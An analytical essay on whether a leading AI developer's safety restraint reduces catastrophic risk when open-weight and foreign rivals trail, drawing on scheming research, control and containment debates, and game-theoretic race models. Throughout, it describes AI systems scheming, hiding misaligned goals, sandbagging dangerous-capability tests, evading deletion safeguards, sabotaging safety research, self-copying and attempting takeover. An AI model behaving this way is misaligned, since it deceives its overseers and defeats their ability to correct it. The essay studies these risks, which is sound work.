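# Whether the leading AI developer's safety restraint matters when open-weight and foreign rivals trail

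## The question, the developers and the terms

Writers on AI safety use "restraint" to describe a company's decision to build advanced AI more slowly, train it differently or withhold a finished model because it thinks the faster course is dangerous. The effect of restraint depends partly on what other developers do. In 2026 the most capable AI systems come from a few American companies, which sell access to their models but keep the models private. Other developers, most of them Chinese, are some months behind and publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. If the leading company shows restraint and those behind it do not, its restraint may prevent a disaster or may only postpone one. The disaster considered here is scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while covertly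 pursuing its own.

Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and its researchers suspect the next model will be able to deceive them. The developer can train that model now and keep its lead, or it can use the three months for testing and safer training methods and start on the model at about the same time as its rival starts on its own.

The case for using the three months on safety begins with where effective scheming is likely to appear first. An AI can scheme effectively only if it can plan over many steps, notice when people are watching and keep its deceptions consistent. The first AI able to do all this well will probably appear at the capability frontier, the level of the most capable systems in existence, released or not. Many faults of machine learning fade as models improve, but OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) predicts that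 scheming will become a greater problem because stronger models will be better at it. So the leader's researchers face the danger first, with no earlier case to learn from, and their mistakes could cause damage before any rival has a comparable model. If they use the three months well, they have a trustworthy AI of that strength at about the time a careless rival has an untrustworthy one. They can use it to look for signs of scheming and repair software that a rogue AI might break into, and they can share the training methods that worked. The rest of the world would then be better at containment, meaning detecting and stopping a follower's scheming AI before it does irreversible harm.

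The opposing case is that the leader's restraint only delays the danger. Three months later, the follower has a model as capable as the one that worried the leader. If the follower has done none of the safety work, its model is as likely to scheme as the leader's would have been, and the world faces the same danger in March instead of December. The world may even be worse off, because the careful developer has used up its lead and a careless one has caught up. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but is writing for himself, grants much of this in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He supports restraint in general, but points out that a lead provides only as much time as its own length, and that if one developer leaves the race, those who stay in it still pose the risk.

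In an earlier essay in his series, Carlsmith gives each developer a "safety range", the most powerful AI it can build safely, and the task is to keep whatever it builds within that range. Restraint keeps the leader's own models within its range but does nothing directly for a less patient follower with a narrower one, though the leader can widen the follower's range by sharing its research. If the follower builds beyond its range, how much that matters depends on whether an AI is dangerous because it is far more capable than everything around it or because it has passed some fixed level of ability.

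### Scheming and misuse

OpenAI explains scheming with the analogy of a stock trader whose goal is to earn as much as possible. Breaking the law often earns more than obeying it, so a trader without integrity may break it and hide the evidence. To an outsider, a trader who hides the evidence well looks as lawful as an honest one, and more successful.

The research literature defines scheming more strictly. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) counts an AI as scheming only if it is misaligned, meaning its objectives differ from those its developers intended, hides this, and acts strategically, with plans of several steps. A chatbot that claims to have finished a task it never attempted has deceived its user, but it may have no plan beyond the next reply. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), also stresses that deception alone is not scheming. An AI that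 picked up the wrong goal in training is not necessarily scheming either, since it might pursue that goal openly.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects incidents from public sources, already describes small cases in which coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision) schemed to get around safeguards against deleting files, and important files were lost. Such episodes are mild partly because of the setting and partly because the aim may last no longer than the task. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* suggests that the most worrying schemer would hold the same goals in every conversation, probably because training had fixed them in its parameters, and could reason towards them without writing anything down. An AI whose hidden aims changed from one use to the next would be a local problem and easier to deal with.

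Misuse is a different danger, and the one people usually have in mind when they object to open-weight models. The AI does what a user with bad intentions asks, so it needs no aims of its own. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an example. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the fix can become public before users receive the update. Epoch's researchers gave such fixes to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce and needed a single click from the victim.

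Misuse and scheming call for different defences, so an argument about one may not apply to the other. Controlling who can use a model helps prevent misuse. If a leader keeps a skilled hacking model private for some months, software makers have time to fix the vulnerabilities it can exploit, even if an open-weight model of equal skill follows. Controlling access does much less against scheming, because the threat comes from the model itself and the people it deceives may be its makers. Open weights make both dangers harder to manage, since a developer cannot recall the copies and anyone can remove the safeguards. But an open-weight model that is very useful to criminals may still be bad at scheming.

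### Leads and what they pay for

The safety tax is the capability, time or money that a developer gives up to make its AI safer. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarises a paper written with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, presents a simple model in which each developer divides its spending between safety, which sets the probability of a disaster, and performance, which sets how well it competes. The tax need not be financial. Carlsmith mentions the competitive disadvantage of keeping an AI's reasoning in a form that people can read. If a model would do better by reasoning in a private shorthand, a developer that forbids the shorthand gives up capability for the chance to check the model's reasoning.

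A lead lets a developer bear this tax without falling behind. The lead is the time a follower would need, at its present pace, to reach the leader's present capability. Researchers can't observe this directly because it concerns the future, so they measure follower lag, the time between the leader reaching some level and a follower reaching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well. If a follower is speeding up, its past lag overstates the remaining lead. A comparison of public models understates the lead if the leader has a stronger model that it has not released, and Raschka notes that companies may have privately reached the scores he uses at an earlier date.

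A developer spends its lead when it uses the time on safety instead of further capability. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" and distinguishes it from dropping out of the race, where a developer slows down or stops even though others will pass it. One of the plans in Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) has a leading company spend a lead of two to nine months on misalignment work.

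A developer's lead limits how much safety work it can do before a follower catches up. Assume that progress depends only on effort and that the two would otherwise move at the same pace. A leader three months ahead that stops all work on capability can do three months of safety work before the follower draws level. If it moves only half its effort to safety, the follower takes six months to draw level, and the leader again does three months' worth of safety work. Moving only half the effort does change what the researchers have to study, because the leader's models keep improving, and later models will resemble a dangerous schemer more closely than earlier ones.

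However, the assumption that followers would keep their pace if the leader slowed down is doubtful. Followers can train their models on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), and a follower that depends on the leader's models may slow down when the leader does. The lead would then last longer than calculated.

The leading developer may also be unable to tell whether the safety work it does during its lead has succeeded. Training a model not to scheme may remove the scheming or teach the model to hide it better, and OpenAI concedes that the two results look the same from the outside. A company could therefore devote its whole lead to safety in good faith and produce only a model that is better at hiding its scheming.

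### Restraint in training and restraint in release

A developer can show restraint by training more slowly or by safer methods, which affects what AI systems exist, or by withholding a model it has already trained, which affects only who can use it. The difference matters a great deal for scheming, though public discussion often treats the two as the same.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is an example of restraint in release. In April the company announced a model called Claude Mythos and said it was too dangerous to release. Willison (2026) recalls in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that the reason was its skill in cybersecurity, which included finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, which Willison calls a "defanged Mythos" because it blocked attempts to use it for security work. This was a measure against misuse.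 Mythos itself had existed since the spring, and restricting public access did not change any aims it had.

A model used only inside the company can still scheme. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies govern the AI they use internally, describes several ways this could happen. The model might deliberately do poorly on tests of its knowledge of chemical or biological weapons, and so escape stricter safeguards. It might gather computing power for itself, or sabotage the safety research meant to produce better-behaved successors. These cases are hypothetical, but a company that uses its best model for AI research gives that model some of the access it would need to do these things.

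Slower training also shrinks the lead, whereas withholding a model reduces the developer's sales but lets it keep training, using the withheld model to help, and leaves rivals with no outputs to distil. A leader might therefore be quite restrained about releasing models while moving further ahead, and the danger of scheming at the frontier would grow where outsiders are least able to see it.

### Who leads and who follows in December 2026

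The leading AI developers are three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and which of them is first depends on the test. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI systems, ranks Anthropic's newest model first of 74 for general ability in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to law, but said it was bad at software engineering. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the same two models lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Google is close behind. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put its Gemini 4 Argon at 166 on that index, against 169 for the Anthropic and OpenAI models that then shared the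 lead.

Chinese developers of open-weight models come next. The strongest of these models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best closed model on public sale, by Raschka's count. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December and is about six months behind. "Follower" therefore covers any developer behind the frontier, including American companies, whether or not they publish their weights.

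The three-month lead belongs to a group of companies. The gaps within the group are far shorter, and the order changes. According to Epoch AI's list of models that have held the top score on its index, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI retook it with o3 on 16 April. A company with a sixteen-day lead cannot spend three months on safety and stay ahead. If Anthropic alone slowed its training today, OpenAI or Google would probably benefit well before Moonshot did, and the safety of the next frontier model would then depend on how careful that company was.

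The leading companies could use the whole three months only if they slowed down together, which Carlsmith calls collective restraint. Leading developers called for slower progress in 2026, which raised the same problem of joint action. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful that domestic regulation could bring about collective restraint between companies in one country, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American. An American law could bind all three, and Amazon, but it would leave Moonshot and Z.ai free to continue.

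## Does the danger come from the most capable AI or from every AI past a threshold?

If an American law slowed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a Chinese developer such as Moonshot or Z.ai would eventually build a model as strong as the one that had prompted the law. Writers on AI risk disagree about how dangerous that later model would be. On the threshold view, it would be just as dangerous as the American one, because any AI with enough awareness of its situation, enough skill at planning and enough ability to act in the world can do irreversible harm, whoever builds it and whenever it arrives. On the relative view, a scheming AI is dangerous only if it outmatches the AIs and institutions guarding against it. A model that would have caused a disaster in December might then be manageable in March if those defenses had improved enough in the meantime.

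### The threshold view

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* lists three conditions an AI must meet before it can scheme. It must understand that it is a model in training and know what the training rewards. It must care about results beyond the "episode", the stretch of time over which training pushes it to do well. And it must conclude that performing well now will bring more power later, to itself or to other AIs. Carlsmith gave a gut estimate of about 25% for the chance that an AI would be scheming if it were somewhat better than humans, had goals, understood its situation, and had been trained with the ordinary methods of 2023.

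A schemer also has to be able to act on its aims. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists relevant properties from published accounts of how people might lose control of AI. They include acting independently, seeking power, and copying itself onto computers that its developer does not run. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in frontier models, adds that an AI needs both the abilities and the inclination to use them. None of these factors involves the date or which other AIs exist, so they fit the threshold view well.

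The view is most persuasive for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare people who hope to control a hostile superintelligence to small children who hope to control an adult. They think the only chance to stop it would come before it reached that level. That chance might be brief. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, predicts that AI with human-level generality will quickly lead to superintelligence.

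Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, sets the threshold lower. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, he argues that AIs no smarter than people could defeat us if they outnumbered us, had more resources and worked together.

### The relative view

Karnofsky's argument about numbers can also support the relative view. If a rogue AI would win by having more workers and resources than its opponents, it matters whether the opponents have AIs too. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022), an essay on what a developer should do when it is close to building very powerful AI, divides developers into the cautious and the incautious. Karnofsky hopes that the cautious ones together will always be strong enough to stop the others from deploying misaligned AI, or to stop that AI from causing a catastrophe. A cautious developer can't do its part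 by giving up AI altogether, because the incautious would then probably end up with the stronger systems. It has to move slowly enough to avoid causing a catastrophe itself, but fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower it.

Barak (2025), a computer scientist at Harvard, makes a bolder claim in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, that humanity can survive a superintelligence with the wrong aims. His example is Kim Jong Un, a badly "misaligned" man with an estimated fifty or more nuclear bombs. In the online discussion of the piece, Barak added that the rogue AI would have to be as badly outmatched as North Korea is by the United States, and that a contest like the one between the United States and Russia would be too close. His argument therefore gives little reassurance if the leader stops and a careless follower catches up.

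On the relative view, the same AI could be a small problem in one setting and a catastrophe in another. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the term "nuisance rogue" for an AI that resists shutdown and could do real harm but lacks the ability or access that would make it hard to contain. The other extreme is a rogue that has entrenched itself, may control money or physical assets, and prepares for what its opponents will try. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on detecting such incidents from public information, also treats loss of control as a matter of degree.

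Good containment might also make an AI less likely to scheme. *Scheming AIs* points out that prisoners have less reason to plan an escape from a secure prison. The same holds for an AI with other things it could pursue. Carlsmith imagines a model at a second-tier company that foresees a general AI uprising in a few years. Scheming would be a poor bet for that model because, even if it hid its aims and survived until then, so many AIs with different aims would be competing for power that it might end up with none.

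Some AIs would attempt a takeover even if it would probably fail. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and could make a dozen during training, or 10<sup>70</sup> if it took over the world. Even a tiny chance of success would be enough for it to try. An AI that expects its developer to delete it also has little to lose, so *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* predicts that some AIs may rebel while they are still weaker than humanity. People would have a good chance of defeating them and would learn from the attempt.

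For AIs at roughly human level, the relative view seems better. For example, whether an AI can copy itself onto outside computers depends on both its skill and how well the owners protect those computers. The threshold view becomes stronger as the AI's lead over everything that might oppose it grows. It would also be right about much weaker AIs if attack were so much easier than defence that even a well-equipped defender would lose.

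### Keeping the leader's own AI honest

The leader's restraint could reduce the risk by keeping its own AI from scheming, by giving the world a trustworthy AI to use for containment, or by producing safety research that followers adopt.

On both views, the leading developer has reason to keep its own AI from scheming, because the first schemer of a given strength would face the weakest opposition. That schemer might also be doing the developer's AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that misaligned agents given this work could influence the training of stronger successors to make them misaligned too, or to give them hidden backdoors. A single failure at the leading company could then spread to every later model it built.

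A model too weak to escape might find it hard to benefit from scheming through its successors. *Scheming AIs* describes three generations of a model, of which only the last is strong enough to escape. The first gains from scheming only if it can shape the second's goals and the second can then shape the third's, all while people monitor and retrain them. The first might not know how to do this. But Carlsmith also allows that successive models from one company could end up with similar goals without this influence, which would give the first a reason to help the third escape.

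If attack is easier than defence, an honest AI at the leading company does not make a follower's scheming AI less dangerous. The same is true if a careless rival reaches the threshold first. Karnofsky warns that thieves who took the leader's weights would have the whole system, and they might be much less careful with it. On the threshold view, then, the leader's care removes only one of several sources of catastrophe.

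### Using a trustworthy AI for containment

A trustworthy AI could patch software and, as Karnofsky suggests, help governments watch for dangerous projects. A rogue AI would also find it harder to earn money or win allies if it had to compete with safe AIs of similar strength.

How much this helps depends on the offence–defence balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines by comparing what each side must invest to win. If every dollar of attack takes ten dollars of defence to stop, a rogue AI with a small share of the world's resources could beat a much larger coalition. Rendall and colleagues cite Byrnes's essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) as one warning that AI could favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a study suggesting that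 attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that AI built for defence can speed up attack.

Defenders also have to deal with every kind of attack. In the discussion of *Six thoughts on AI safety*, one commenter objects to Barak that each dangerous technology is a separate way to lose, and that rapid AI progress could bring many of them within a few years. Defence might be possible in principle but come too late, just as people in 1825 could not have stopped an asteroid even if later generations might do so quickly. Another commenter thinks that about fifty biologists trying to cause maximum damage could build mirror bacteria, organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones, and could probably kill most of humanity. A third thinks this is too hard and that people could counter it. The commenter who raised mirror bacteria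 still believes that humans with AI help might win a war against a rogue AI more capable than they are, though people might have to live inside sealed laboratories.

Other arguments favour the defenders. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks a country could protect its nuclear deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Barak emphasises detection, since an attacker has to get past an AI's refusals only once but has to escape notice every time if the company watches for suspicious activity. Something similar should hold for a scheming AI under constant monitoring, although a clever one may know what its monitors look for.

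Defence takes time whichever side has the advantage, and the leader may have only three months. Barak gives the example of MD5, a method for checking that a file has not changed. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it in 1996 and practical attacks followed in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. An AI could find thousands of flaws in a few weeks, but the owners of the affected systems would still have to install the fixes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that better defensive tools do not help companies that fail to invest in them. Governments also need to prepare, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) calls it a blind spot that their defence planners prepare for hostile states and human groups but not for an AI acting on its own.

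Barak also doubts the plan to use AI for safety first and for everything else afterwards, because he expects no clear gap between the arrival of an AI that can do expert safety research and the widespread use of powerful AI agents. He would rather developers always devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety. A leader that did this would accept a continuous slowdown for safety instead of using up its lead all at once.

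Open weights make containment even harder, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) stresses that the risks spread across borders. If an open-weight model turned out to be a schemer, thousands of people might already have a copy, most of them without any monitoring. However, although the weights are easy to copy, running a large model takes a lot of hardware. The number of copies running at once depends on how many chips they can use, so defenders who monitored large data centres could limit how many copies of a rogue model were running, even though they could not recall the weights.

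The relative view also gives the leader a strong reason not to fall behind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI progress becomes very fast, because months might separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it. In that case, a developer that was three months ahead and paused for six could have to defend against a much stronger AI. Staying level with rivals may not be enough either, as Rendall and colleagues warn that a well-behaved AI may not remain so if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

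### Sharing what the leader learns

The leader's research can reduce the risk from a follower's AI without anyone having to fight that AI, by widening the range of AI the follower can build safely. Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. Safety research is a heat lamp that melts the slime, tests for danger are a torch for finding it, and restraint is standing still until the way is clear. To extend his analogy, a leader that takes its time can tell followers where the slime was and how to build the lamp.

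This benefit would remain even if a rival overtook the leader or attackers had a large advantage over defenders, because the safety research makes the follower's AI less likely to scheme at all. But the follower has to adopt the research. Karnofsky finds the situation nerve-wracking even if safety turns out to be fairly easy and adds only about 10% to the effort of building a powerful AI, because so many developers might skip the extra work. A follower that adopted the methods but published its weights could not stop others from retraining the model carelessly.

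Sharing can also backfire. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment research speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. For instance, a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and a careless trailing developer might want it for that reason alone. Karnofsky would share safety techniques widely but be selective about sharing demonstrations of what the strongest AIs can do, since these demonstrations might spur others to race harder.

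Evidence that a model had schemed could matter more than any technique. One participant in the discussion of *Six thoughts on AI safety* thinks that catching an AI scheming might change what organisations do. That would depend on why they are racing. Proof could persuade some developers to stop if they race because they aren't very worried, but developers who race because they fear each other may believe the proof and carry on. In a 2022 essay, Karnofsky worried about two companies in the latter position, which would both love to slow down but each feared the other. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, he rejected the idea that AI developers in general are in this position.

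### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how these disagreements affect the value of restraint. Suppose there are two developers, and the leader's AI comes first. Let *p* be the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe. If it does not, the follower's AI arrives; let *q* be the chance that this AI schemes and *d* the chance that containment then fails. The total risk is

Risk = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *d*

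Suppose, for illustration, that restraint cuts *p* from 0.3 to 0.1 and that *q* is 0.3. On the threshold view, nothing can contain a scheming AI, so *d* is 1. Restraint then cuts the risk from 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. On the relative view, containment might usually work. If *d* is 0.2, restraint cuts the risk from 0.34 to 0.15.

Restraint therefore helps on either view, by 14 percentage points when containment always fails and by 19 when it usually succeeds. This is a weaker reply than it looks to the claim that restraint merely delays the danger, because the formula favours restraint by treating the two AIs' chances of scheming as independent. Even in cases where the leader's AI would have schemed without special care, the formula gives the follower's AI only a 30% chance of scheming, though the follower takes no care.

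Now assume instead that ordinary training produces a schemer for both developers in 30% of possible worlds and for neither in the other 70%. Without restraint, the leader's AI causes a catastrophe in the whole 30%. With restraint, the leader's care fails in 10% of worlds and succeeds in 20%. In that 20%, the careless follower's AI still schemes, and whether it causes a catastrophe depends on containment. If *d* is 1, the total risk with restraint is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, the same as without restraint. If *d* is 0.2, the total is 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.14.

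| Do the developers fail independently? | Chance that containment fails (*d*) | Risk without restraint | Risk with restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Yes | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| No, in the same worlds | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| No, in the same worlds | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Resolving the dispute therefore depends on how well a scheming AI can be contained and how strongly scheming is correlated across developers. Restraint reduces the danger as well as delaying it, unless containment is hopeless and the follower's AI schemes in every world where the leader's would have. Containment matters most when scheming is correlated. Lowering *d* from 1 to 0.2 then raises the benefit of restraint from 0 to 16 points, compared with a rise from 14 to 19 points when scheming is independent.

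With the same numbers, restraint can also do harm. Suppose containment works well (*d* = 0.2) as long as the leader stays ahead, but fails completely if the leader pauses for so long that a careless rival overtakes it. If the developers' chances are independent, the pause raises the risk from 0.34 to 0.37. If they are correlated, the risk is 0.30 either way. It might therefore be sensible for a leader to use its lead to pause, but a mistake to pause for so long that it is overtaken.

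More followers would weaken the case for restraint if failures are independent and can't be contained. With three careless followers instead of one, and *d* at 1, restraint cuts the risk only from 0.76 to 0.69, because at least one of the three will probably produce a schemer whatever the leader does. If *d* is 0.2 for each follower, restraint cuts the risk from 0.42 to 0.25.

### How correlated are the developers' fates?

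There are good reasons to expect some correlation in whether different developers' AIs go wrong. Carlsmith treats which training methods lead to scheming as a technical fact "set by Nature". If a common method produces schemers, it should do so for developers in both California and Beijing. A failed training run is also very expensive, so followers have an incentive to copy whatever worked for the leader. A participant in the discussion of *Six thoughts on AI safety* expects that if different companies' AIs go wrong, they will do so for the same reason.

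Perfect correlation is unlikely, though. Developers train their models on different tasks and data, and a reply in the same discussion notes that artificial training data made for alignment can change an AI's values considerably. *Scheming AIs* also raises the possibility that a model that happens to acquire a schemer's goal early in training could keep it, even if the training process would otherwise have favoured a different kind of model. Two runs of nearly the same method could then turn out differently, and a careless follower might avoid producing a schemer by chance.

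Copying could also spread the leader's precautions, if they require few resources and the leader publishes them. In the worst case in the table, both developers fail in the same worlds and containment never works. If the leader's published methods prevented the follower's AI from scheming in half of the worlds where they prevented the leader's AI from scheming, the risk with restraint would be 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 instead of 0.30.

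## What mathematical models of AI races say, and a laboratory test

The calculation above assumed that the leader takes care and the follower does not. Economists and political scientists have built models to explain why developers make such choices. In each model, developers weigh the gain from moving faster against the chance of a disaster. The modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. Most of the numbers are invented, so the results can show what restraint depends on, but not how likely a disaster is.

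### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects what happens next. At a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

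A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a team with an *e* of 0.4 considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level at least Δ below the leader's level, *s*. It can then expect at most *s* − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − *e*) × *s* from letting the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as the second amount is at least as large, so the highest safety level the leader can afford is

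*s* = Δ / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead would cut that chance to 20%. Doubling the enmity instead would raise it to 80%. A leader with no lead at all takes no precautions.

In this model, a larger lead therefore lets the leading team take more safety precautions, while hostility between the teams leads it to take fewer. But the race ends when the first AI is built, so the second team can endanger the world only by putting pressure on the leader. The model leaves out the possibility that a careless follower builds an equally powerful AI three months later.

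When capabilities are public, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the second-best team is likely to be closer to the best. For example, if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an 83% chance of disaster with two teams and 92% with five.

Enmity is easier to change than the number of teams. Bova and colleagues consider a "windfall clause", in which every firm promises to give away part of any enormous profits. If the firms pledge half and value the donations as highly as their own success, the clause effectively halves enmity, and the leader can adopt twice as much safety. The clause takes effect only if all the competitors sign, which may be hard to arrange between American and Chinese companies.

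A follower can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a safer but weaker version, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A follower that is far behind or only moderately hostile waits. A very hostile follower that is fairly close cuts corners, because it can still win but only by taking risks, and this may push the leader to take more risks too. The paper compares this follower to a runner who is slightly behind near the end of a race and tempted to cheat. The danger falls if such a follower catches up, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* a smaller gap makes the leader less careful.

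They also found that making a technology safer can encourage states to deploy more dangerous versions of it. This effect, called risk compensation, could offset some of the benefit of a leader sharing its safety research.

### Waiting for safety to catch up

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out time, so it can't show what happens while a leader uses up its lead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let developers speed up and slow down over time to find out when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

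Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. Safety knowledge, which represents progress in alignment research or in the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. It sets a threshold below which AI carries no risk. Once the frontier is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters occur, depends on the distance *D* between the frontier and the threshold, and never falls as *D* grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If a model is already above the threshold when development pauses, it stays dangerous until safety knowledge catches up.

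In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh call "pacing", the follower races while it is behind. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then stops until either safety or the follower catches up. When the firms are level, both pause until safety has caught up, then advance together at speed *g*.

The timing is simple if capability is measured in months of work at full speed. While the leader waits, *D* shrinks by *g* each month, and the lead, *G*, shrinks by one month each month. Safety needs *D*/*g* months to catch up and the follower needs *G* months, so safety gets there first only if

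*D* ≤ *g* × *G*

With a three-month lead and *g* at 0.5, a leader that pauses can start at most 1.5 months above the threshold if safety is to catch up by the time the follower draws level. If it starts one month above, safety catches up after two months, when the leader still leads by one month. It can then advance at half speed without risk until the follower draws level two months later. If it starts two months above, the follower draws level after three months, when the frontier is still half a month too high. Both firms must then pause for a month.

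If the follower never pauses, the frontier starts to rise again when the follower catches up, but it reaches each new level three months later than it would have if the leader had kept racing. In those three months, safety advances by the equivalent of 1.5 months of capability, so *D* is 1.5 months smaller at every later level. In this model, a delay has lasting value even if the follower shows no restraint, because safety knowledge keeps growing and protects everyone equally.

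Whether a profit-seeking leader would accept the delay depends on how the risk compares with the profit from moving faster. Fudenberg and Koh express the risk with a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as profitable as it is under the actual, possibly rising, rate. They compare it with two limits:

Lower limit = (1 − *g*) × (α − β)

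Upper limit = (1 − *g*) × α

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Below the lower limit, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. Above the upper limit, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because even a leader whose rival always races gains by slowing down for a while. Between the limits, both are equilibria.

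In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them, so either outcome is possible. The leader starts at the safety threshold with a small lead. If the follower will slow down after catching up, the leader does best by slowing down now, and both firms stay safe from then on. If the follower will keep racing after catching up, slowing down until the follower catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader, in units of its initial profits. Racing immediately is worth 0.3448, about 1.5% more, so the leader races.

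In both cases, the follower races while it is behind. A leader deciding whether to slow down therefore needs to know what its rival will do after catching up, and it cannot learn much about that from the rival's current racing.

Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. But the leader can begin pacing only if safety is not too far behind. If the frontier is far above the threshold, pacing would mean forgoing growth for a long time while remaining exposed to disaster, so the leader prefers to race forever. A company that waits until its models are far beyond what it knows how to make safe might therefore have no commercial reason to stop.

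### Secrecy, trust and the fear of coming second

AI companies often use a model internally for months before they release it. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh added a delay before each firm's progress becomes visible, earns profits or creates risk. A firm that agreed to move at speed *g* can then race in secret, gaining 1 − *g* months of lead for each month it stays hidden. With *g* at 0.5, six months of secrecy would give it a three-month lead, which its rival could not undo by racing in response. In the middle range of danger, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that third-party evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

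This appears to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowing more about rivals usually increases the danger. The results differ because teams in the older model choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other, so a leader that learns a rival is close behind can only cut its own safety. In the newer model, being watched discourages a firm from speeding up because its rival can respond. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically when they discover they are close.

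An earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), shows how much can depend on trust. In it, two firms race, and a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes solely from pushing the frontier to new levels, so a follower adds no risk by reaching a level the leader has already survived. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they will go no further than the point at which a firm would stop even if it wrongly believed its rival was about to stop and leave it in front.

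The limit disappears if the firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly. Each would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, so both may continue until disaster is certain. The same happens if a firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even though two rational firms would both have preferred to stop.

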